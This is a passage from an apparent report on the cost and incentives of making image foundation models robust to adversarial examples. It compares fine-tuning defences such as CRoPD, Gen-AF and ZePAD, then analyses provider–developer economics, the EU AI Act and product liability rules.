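The attacks seem to interfere with learning at the start. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch. With attacks of up to 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on the car models and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Final results were worse where the delay was longer.

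The remedy is to increase the strength of the attack gradually. The network trains on unaltered images for 12 epochs, the limit then rises in a straight line until epoch 37, and the remaining epochs use the full limit. Jumping straight from no attack to the full limit usually wiped out what the network had learned. These are the clean and robust accuracies for ConvNeXt at 4/255, under a ten-step attack:

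| Starting network | Attack strength in training | Aircraft | Cars | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full from the start | 7.6% / 4.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% | 83.3% / 61.5% |
| Ordinary | Gradual | 78.4% / 38.0% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 89.4% / 61.5% |
| Hardened | Full from the start | 78.3% / 62.0% | 86.1% / 68.4% | 85.2% / 67.1% |
| Hardened | Gradual | 80.2% / 49.7% | 88.4% / 63.9% | 87.9% / 66.9% |

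Starting from a hardened network still raised robust accuracy by 24 points on aircraft, 11 on cars and 6 on Caltech-256, compared with using the gradual method on an ordinary network. But the developer ran the same 50 epochs of adversarial training either way, so in this experiment the provider's work made the model more robust without saving the developer any computation.

By the count used earlier, robust fine-tuning with seven attack steps takes 5.7 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. The gradual method takes about 4.5 times as much if the program skips the attack during the first 12 epochs.

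Starting from a hardened network saves computation if it lets the developer stop training sooner. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, task and method of robust fine-tuning. Hardened networks clearly did best when the developer trained for only five epochs or trained only the head. Five epochs of robust fine-tuning with ten attack steps take about three-quarters as much computation as 50 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, so almost anyone who can adapt a model can do it.

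With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ordinary networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best. This may be due more to their data than to their lack of hardening, because all five hardened networks in the study were pretrained on ImageNet alone, while some of the ordinary ones were pretrained on collections many times larger. The study also found that robust pretraining helped less in larger networks, but its largest network had only about 90 million parameters, so the results don't show how a model like ΔCLIP would compare.

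### A filter in front of a frozen model

Liu and colleagues tried to achieve robustness without attacking or changing the foundation model. Their method, CRoPD, first passes each image through a small auto-encoder, a network that compresses the image and then reconstructs it. The auto-encoder learns to reconstruct images faithfully and to give the attacked and unaltered versions of an image nearly the same compressed form. The developer then trains a linear head on the foundation model's output for the reconstructed images.

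The results vary widely between datasets. The robust accuracies below are the lowest that Liu and colleagues report under any of their attacks:

| Dataset | Clean, no filter | Clean, CRoPD | Robust, no filter | Robust, CRoPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 79.3% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.9% | 83.8% | 1.7% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 80.1% | 4.4% | 18.3% |
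| Tiny ImageNet | 67.2% | 65.8% | 7.1% | 18.7% |

Even these figures may be too high. On CIFAR-10, CRoPD was 66.1% accurate under AutoAttack but 40.3% accurate under a plain 20-step attack, although AutoAttack is meant to be the stronger attack. Something in the filter or the test set-up probably stopped AutoAttack from working properly, and an attack designed for the filter might reduce accuracy further than either. On CIFAR-100, an auto-encoder trained without any attacks was 18.5% accurate under AutoAttack, about the same as CRoPD.

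Liu and colleagues also compared CRoPD with robust fine-tuning of the whole model, on the simpler task of telling aeroplanes from cars. Under the 20-step attack, robust fine-tuning reached 95.4% accuracy, while CRoPD reached 80.3%, or 87.0% if the head also had adversarial training. Robust fine-tuning took up to ten times as long as ordinary training. CRoPD avoids most of that extra time, but the developer has to train a new filter for each dataset and the operator has to run it on every query.

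### Costs that come back

A new model generation usually changes what the encoder's outputs represent, so heads trained for the old version no longer work. Even a developer who chose the method that needs the least compute then has to train a new head and repeat the robustness tests. CRoPD has an advantage here because its filter is trained without access to the foundation model and could be kept. The provider also has to repeat adversarial pretraining for each generation it trains from scratch. If that pretraining must serve 571 tasks to recover its extra compute, as in the earlier example, each such generation needs another 571.

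Users also face more work when new threats appear. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, point out that training a model separately with each of several defence methods multiplies the training time by the number of methods. Their approach, HyperAT, picks one of four methods at random for each batch and combines what the network learns from them, so it needs 40 epochs instead of 160. On CIFAR-10 it reached 50.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.6% for standard adversarial training of the whole network. But all four methods trained against the same 8/255 limit, so this result doesn't show that HyperAT would withstand a different threat model.

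HyperAT also adjusts only 18 million parameters, while full fine-tuning adjusts 85 million. This saves storage when a developer has many versions of a model, but it saves little of the computation in adversarial training because every attack step still runs forward and backward through the whole network. With ten attack steps, skipping the gradients for the frozen parameters would save at most 1/23 of the computation.

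For a small product, the computation is cheap. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training images and a network that takes 30 billion FLOPs per forward pass. Training for fifty epochs with seven attack steps takes about ten minutes on an H100, at the speed assumed earlier, and costs about 50 cents. Running AutoAttack on 10,000 test images takes up to an hour and three-quarters and costs about $5. By comparison, a specialist's week of designing attacks would cost the $4,000 assumed earlier. A shared model therefore saves small developers very little if it only spares them some attack steps. The saving matters more for larger products, such as the LLaVA model whose second training round occupied 32 GPUs for a day and a half.

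The provider's tests can't replace each developer's own. John and Behmanush, in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, tested three ordinary networks that they had fine-tuned on four small image datasets. Under the weakest version of an iterative attack, MobileNet was the most robust on handwritten digits, with 91.1% accuracy against 59.0% for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 the order reversed, with 41.7% for MobileNet and 49.4% for ResNet-50, so a developer who chose MobileNet for its results on digits would have picked the less robust of the two for CIFAR-10.

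This is a small study, and its attacks look weak. John and Behmanush allowed changes of up to 0.5, which would normally mean half the range from black to white, yet the networks still classified 14% to 23% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A strong attack allowed changes that large should reduce accuracy to almost zero. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the exact figures are weak evidence about hardened models. The reversal does fit the results from Nern and colleagues, whose ImageNet encoder kept 85.3% robust accuracy on one task and none on another. John and Behmanush also ran short of computing power and tested fewer models than they had planned, a limit that many downstream developers would share.

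### One attack on many products

An attacker, like a provider, can spread costs over many products. If hundreds of products use one public encoder, an attacker can download it and look for changes to images that disrupt its output, without knowing what any of the products do. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports that such attacks succeed against encoders from ten pretraining methods. An attacker who spends $10,000 attacking an encoder used in 500 products spends $20 per product.

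These attacks carry over because adaptation often changes the encoder very little. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* that someone who has the public encoder knows almost as much about the product as someone with a full copy of it. When they adversarially trained only the head, the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average.

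They also found that attacks transferred less well to products built on an encoder with different pretraining data. A market with many separately trained models therefore gives some protection that a single shared model removes. Suppose 100 products each have a 1% chance of being broken this year. On average one will be broken, whether or not they share a model. But if they share a model with a single common weakness, there is a 1% chance that all 100 will be broken together, which is almost impossible if they use separate models and fail independently.

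In Gen-AF, Zhou and colleagues' defence, each developer repairs the encoder while adapting it. The first stage uses adversarial training. To help preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining, this stage trains it at a fiftieth of the head's learning rate and penalises changes in the similarity between its representations of different images. The second stage uses ordinary training on the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness, to recover clean accuracy.

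On STL10, a set of everyday photographs, an epoch of Gen-AF took 20.9 seconds, compared with 60.9 for fine-tuning with TRADES. Clean accuracy was 82.1% with Gen-AF and 67.4% with TRADES, and accuracy under the shared attack was 77.5% and 67.4%. Gen-AF is probably faster partly because the published algorithm makes the adversarial examples only once, before fine-tuning begins. Stored examples normally become less useful as the model changes, but these remain useful because the assumed attacker also works from the original encoder. They would prepare the model less well for an attacker who has the fine-tuned version.

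Gen-AF has to run again for every task. A provider, or a group of users, could instead repair the encoder once for all tasks. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* attempts this with ZePAD, which combines three encoders, two of them adversarially fine-tuned and the third trained only on unaltered images. Each encoder has its own head, and more confident heads get more weight. A head's weight is proportional to *me*<sup>3(*m*−0.5)</sup>, where *m* is the highest probability it assigns to any class, so a head with *m* = 0.9 counts about six times as much as one with *m* = 0.5.

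The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under a shared attack, averaged over 11 public encoders:

| Task | No repair | One repair, using CIFAR-10 | Separate repair, using the task's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.6% / 52.0% | 84.9% / 73.2% | 82.5% / 73.1% |
| Animals | 88.5% / 54.2% | 92.1% / 73.9% | 98.1% / 88.5% |
| Road signs | 79.2% / 17.2% | 83.3% / 55.0% | 94.5% / 74.9% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1% / 33.2% | 65.3% / 51.3% | 73.4% / 62.5% |
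| House numbers | 66.4% / 13.1% | 77.1% / 59.5% | 94.6% / 87.0% |

One repair made all five products more robust and, on average, more accurate on unaltered images. This is the best answer to the worry about shared weakness, because the connection that spreads an attack can also spread the repair. But a separate repair added another 11 to 28 points of robust accuracy on every task except STL10, whose pictures resemble those in CIFAR-10. A company whose product reads road signs, for example, would have good reason to pay for a separate repair.

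ZePAD also shifts some of the computation to the operator, who has to run three encoders on every query instead of one. Leaving out the encoder trained on unaltered images would cut this computation by a third, but in one test it lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

The paper claims a large advantage over Gen-AF in clean accuracy, saying that Gen-AF reduced it from 82.0% to 68.7%. Those figures match Zhou and colleagues' results for two encoders pretrained on different data. The encoder that scored 68.7% after Gen-AF had scored 62.8% before it, so Gen-AF raised its accuracy.

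In ZePAD's main tests, the attacker has the original public encoder but not the repaired ones. If a provider publishes the repaired encoders, attackers can download them and develop new attacks. A provider that hosts the model can keep the repaired version private and switch every customer to it on the same day, although customers may then need new heads and new tests. Developers who downloaded the old encoder stay exposed until they replace it themselves.

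## Who has an incentive or a legal duty to pay?

A provider that hardens a foundation model once can save its customers computation, but it may earn nothing for this, because buyers can see clean accuracy and price far more easily than robustness. From December 2027, EU law will place most of the duty to defend high-risk systems on the company responsible for the finished system. New EU liability rules for defective software, which apply from 9 December 2026, give sellers a financial reason to pay for defences.

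### When the party that can pay doesn't bear the loss

The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. In one of his examples, when an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

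Liability can therefore affect the quality of a defence as well as how much a company spends on it. A company that has to pay for the damage from successful attacks wants a defence that survives strong ones, but a company that only has to show customers that it has a defence can choose the cheapest one that passes a weak test.

Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but not even $1 to stop criminals using that machine to attack Amazon. A foundation-model provider is in a similar position when an attacker causes errors in a product that another company built on its model. The product's users and bystanders suffer most of the harm, while the provider may lose only some reputation and future fees.

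Providers also compete for developers. Anderson explains that software platforms win markets by attracting application developers, so platform owners tend to leave out security features that make developers' work harder. Because being early also matters, it is rational to release a product quickly and fix its security later. Adversarial pretraining delays the release and usually lowers clean accuracy, and every developer notices these drawbacks even though few will ever see an attack.

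### Why buyers may not reward robustness

Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's used-car example to explain how bad products drive out good ones. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay about $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

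The problem is worse for robust models because they usually have lower clean accuracy, the measure buyers can easily check. A buyer who chooses by clean accuracy will therefore tend to reject the robust model even if both cost the same. *Information Security Economics – and Beyond* (Anderson and Moore, 2007) makes the general point that developers don't get paid for strengthening their code when most users can't recognise good security.

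Published test results, such as those on RobustBench, can help with open models. Customers of a hosted model usually have to rely on weaker attacks or on the provider's own results.

Who chooses the tester also matters. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government tested products that it intended to use itself. Later schemes let the seller choose and pay the evaluator. Anderson found that this encouraged sellers to shop around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Sellers of robust models could similarly test them against a weak attack, perhaps without realising it was weak, as many researchers have done.

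### Can licence fees recover the cost?

Kumano and colleagues proposed that providers recover the cost of adversarial pretraining through licences or query charges. Whether they can depends on what competitors offer. Anderson points out that software is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition on price alone pushes the price towards zero. Two providers with equally robust models can undercut each other until neither recovers its training costs. A provider with the only robust model can charge up to what customers would otherwise spend on defending their own models.

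Customers who are expensive to lose can also provide the money to pay for defences. A developer who changes encoders has to train new heads and repeat the tests. If that work costs $5,000, the provider can charge almost $5,000 more than an equally good competitor before the developer has a reason to leave.

The earlier break-even example shows when customers who don't need robustness end up subsidising those who do. Adversarial pretraining takes an extra 4,000 units of computation, and each customer who would otherwise have used adversarial training saves seven. Suppose the provider has 2,000 customers and only 400 of them need robustness:

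| Pricing | Fee per customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | 2 units | The 1,600 who don't need robustness pay 80% of the cost |
| Only the 400 pay | 10 units | Each pays three units more than they save |

In the first row, the provider recovers its costs but the project wastes computation, because it uses 4,000 units to save 2,800. The 1,600 also get lower clean accuracy. If a competitor offered them an undefended model without the surcharge, they would probably leave, and the provider would then be unable to recover its costs.

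If 1,000 customers need robustness, they save 7,000 units, so they could cover the full extra 4,000 themselves and still benefit. To keep the other customers without making them subsidise the defence, the provider could offer them an undefended version, but it would have to train that too. In the example, ordinary pretraining takes 1,000 units and adversarial pretraining takes 5,000, so offering both adds 5,000 units instead of 4,000. The number of customers needing robustness who would have to share that addition for it to be worthwhile rises from about 571 to about 714.

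Hardening a finished model with a method such as FARE avoids most of this problem, because the provider already has the undefended version and the extra training takes little computation. However, the result will probably be less robust.

A provider may also withhold robustness to make its premium version more attractive. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs to discourage passengers who could afford second class. Many software companies similarly disable features in their cheap versions. Once a provider has trained a robust model, giving it to everyone requires no more training, so the provider may keep it from some customers purely to earn more. An undefended model can also harm bystanders who, unlike the railway passengers, didn't choose the cheap version.

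Safeguard classifiers on hosted language models, by contrast, mainly protect the public from misuse, so it makes little sense to charge only the customers who want them.

### How a provider and a developer might split the work

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the relationship as a game between a "generalist", who builds a general-purpose model, and a "domain specialist", who adapts it. In this report's terms, these are the provider and the downstream developer. They move in this order:

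1. They agree what share of the revenue, δ, will go to the provider.
2. The provider raises the model's performance from zero to *q*₀.
3. The developer raises it further, to *q*₁, or uses it as it is.
4. The product earns revenue equal to *q*₁, which they split as agreed.

If the cost of each improvement grows with its square, their profits are

$$U_P=\delta q_1-c_0q_0^2,\qquad U_D=(1-\delta)q_1-c_1(q_1-q_0)^2$$

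where *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive improvements are for the provider and the developer. Each keeps investing until the next improvement would cost more than their own share of the revenue it brings in:

$$q_0=\frac{\delta}{2c_0},\qquad q_1=q_0+\frac{1-\delta}{2c_1}$$

With both costs set to 1 and revenue split equally, the provider raises performance to 0.25 and the developer raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875. A single company that owned both businesses would raise performance to 1 and make a profit of 0.5, compared with their combined 0.375. The separate companies invest too little because each pays the whole cost of its own improvements but receives only half the revenue.

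A provider that could dictate the revenue split wouldn't always take everything. If improvements cost the provider twice as much as the developer (*c*₀ = 2, *c*₁ = 1), the provider's best share is two-thirds, for a profit of 0.167. Taking all the revenue would reduce its profit to 0.125, because the developer would stop contributing.

Laufer and colleagues find that when there are several developers, each one contributes by improving the model, free-rides by selling it unchanged, or abstains from using it. Free-riders still give the provider its share of the revenue. A company that sorts everyday photographs might free-ride on a robust encoder, while a satellite-mapping company might abstain because the encoder works badly on its images. If the provider must offer everyone the same revenue split, terms that suit most developers can drive others away. Separate agreements let the provider ask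 for a smaller share where adaptation is expensive.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

The same researchers extended the game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the simplest version, the companies invest in safety instead of performance. Before they agree on a split, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the provider, the developer or both. If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

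Revenue rises by *r* for each unit of safety. If buyers can't recognise safety and won't pay for it, *r* is zero and neither company invests without a rule. With *r* and both costs set to 1 and an equal split, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Minimum safety required | Safety after the provider's work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
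| Developer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Provider 0.5, developer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, if the provider invested nothing, the product's safety level would be only 0.25 and there would be less revenue to share, so the provider earns more by investing. Once the law requires the developer to reach 0.49, the provider can stop investing and still collect half the revenue. The provider's profit rises, the developer's almost disappears, and the product becomes slightly less safe.

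The effect can be larger. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the developer reduces safety to that minimum, so a rule requiring 0.38 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always a weak rule of this kind that reduces safety if both companies receive part of the revenue.

A strict rule for the developer alone doesn't reduce safety in the example, but the provider takes all the profit. Rules for both companies achieve the same safety and leave both better off than with no rule. Both would benefit from a promise to invest more, but the developer moves last and would gain by breaking it. The law makes the promise enforceable, which gives companies a reason to ask for regulation, as some AI companies have done.

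Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which companies invest in both performance and safety. When only the developer had to meet a safety rule, the provider invested in performance alone. The equivalent in image classification would be a provider that maximises clean accuracy and leaves each downstream developer to pay for adversarial training.

These models leave out much of what makes robustness difficult to pay for. In them, nobody outside the two companies suffers harm, the provider has no competitors, and the regulator can measure safety exactly and enforce the rules. The provider's contribution also survives adaptation in full, whereas in practice ordinary fine-tuning can erase nearly all of a hardened encoder's robustness.

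The backfiring result also applies only if the provider would have paid for some safety without a rule. Nearly all widely used public vision models are undefended, so a rule for downstream developers can't reduce the providers' spending on robustness by much. The danger is greater for hosted language models, whose providers already pay for safeguards.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15, as the European Commission publishes it, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI safety components of some regulated products, such as medical devices.

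The Act uses "robustness" mainly for resistance to errors and faults, and deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Companies must take measures against them "where appropriate". These measures can include detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them, so a company might comply without using adversarial training.

Article 15 doesn't specify a threat model, a minimum robust accuracy or a test. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and calls for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research. Until there are agreed standards, a developer can't work out how much computation compliance will take. Protection at 8/255 may take much more computation than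 protection at 4/255, and the Act doesn't require either.

Companies may be able to meet part of the duty by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

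### Who has to comply, and when

The Act calls the company legally responsible for an AI system its "provider". This may not be the company that trained the underlying model. Under Article 25, in the Commission's text of July 2026, a company becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A developer who turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool would therefore have to meet Article 15.

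The original supplier of the chatbot must cooperate by providing technical documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The law firm Paul, Weiss says that, under draft Commission guidance, suppliers who want to stay outside the high-risk rules would be expected to consistently rule out such uses in their contracts, marketing and technical documents. A supplier can avoid the cost of helping this way, but it gives up customers who want high-risk uses.

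A different part of Article 25 requires a company that supplies only a model, such as an image encoder, to sign an agreement with the company responsible for the high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the responsible company needs. Suppliers of open-source components are generally exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

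Such an agreement could give a developer the gradients needed to run AutoAttack, which would help with the problem of hidden quality. But Article 25 doesn't require the supplier to harden the model or share the cost. Article 55 places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. For most other models, the law resembles the rule in the game that binds only the developer, though its standard is too vague to call weak or strict.

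The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates now in force, including the separate liability rules:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 15 and 25 for listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 15 and 25 for AI in regulated products |
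| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments also removed machinery from the products that the high-risk rules cover directly. The Commission must write similar requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Cars, including the self-driving taxis in earlier examples, also fall under their own sector's safety rules.

Most systems on the market before the relevant date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same system afterwards. This gives companies a reason to release undefended systems early. If retraining a model to make it robust counts as a significant change, they will also have a reason not to retrain it.

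### Liability for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't negligent. The law firm Wolf Theiss says it brings software fully under this kind of liability for the first time. The directive also covers AI, and Covington (2025) notes that people can claim for psychological harm too. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The old rules will still apply to products sold before that date, according to Pinsent Masons.

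Reed Smith, another law firm, says that failing to meet cybersecurity requirements or supply security updates can make a product defective, and that companies can't use contracts to escape liability for this. The directive also makes more companies in the supply chain potentially liable. It lets courts presume some facts in the claimant's favour unless the company disproves them, which moves part of the burden of proof to the company, much as American law did for disputed cash withdrawals.

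Liability can change whether a defence is worth buying. In the earlier example, a $1,810 defence would have prevented $5,000 of expected damage, but the developer did better without it because the developer would have borne only a tenth of that damage. If the law made the developer bear more than about 36% of it, buying the defence would be cheaper.

A shared model could create an even stronger incentive. Suppose 500 products use it, hardening would prevent $5,000 of expected damage per product, and courts make the provider pay 1% of the damage. Hardening would then save the provider $50 per product, or $25,000 in total. That would pay for a short round of hardening, but probably not for adversarial pretraining from scratch.

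A developer's incentive to pay for defences depends on when courts treat a vulnerable model as defective. Even the best CIFAR-10 models fail on about a quarter of attacked images, so a successful attack alone is weak evidence of a defect. A defect would be easier to show if the developer had ignored a well-known attack that an affordable defence would have stopped.
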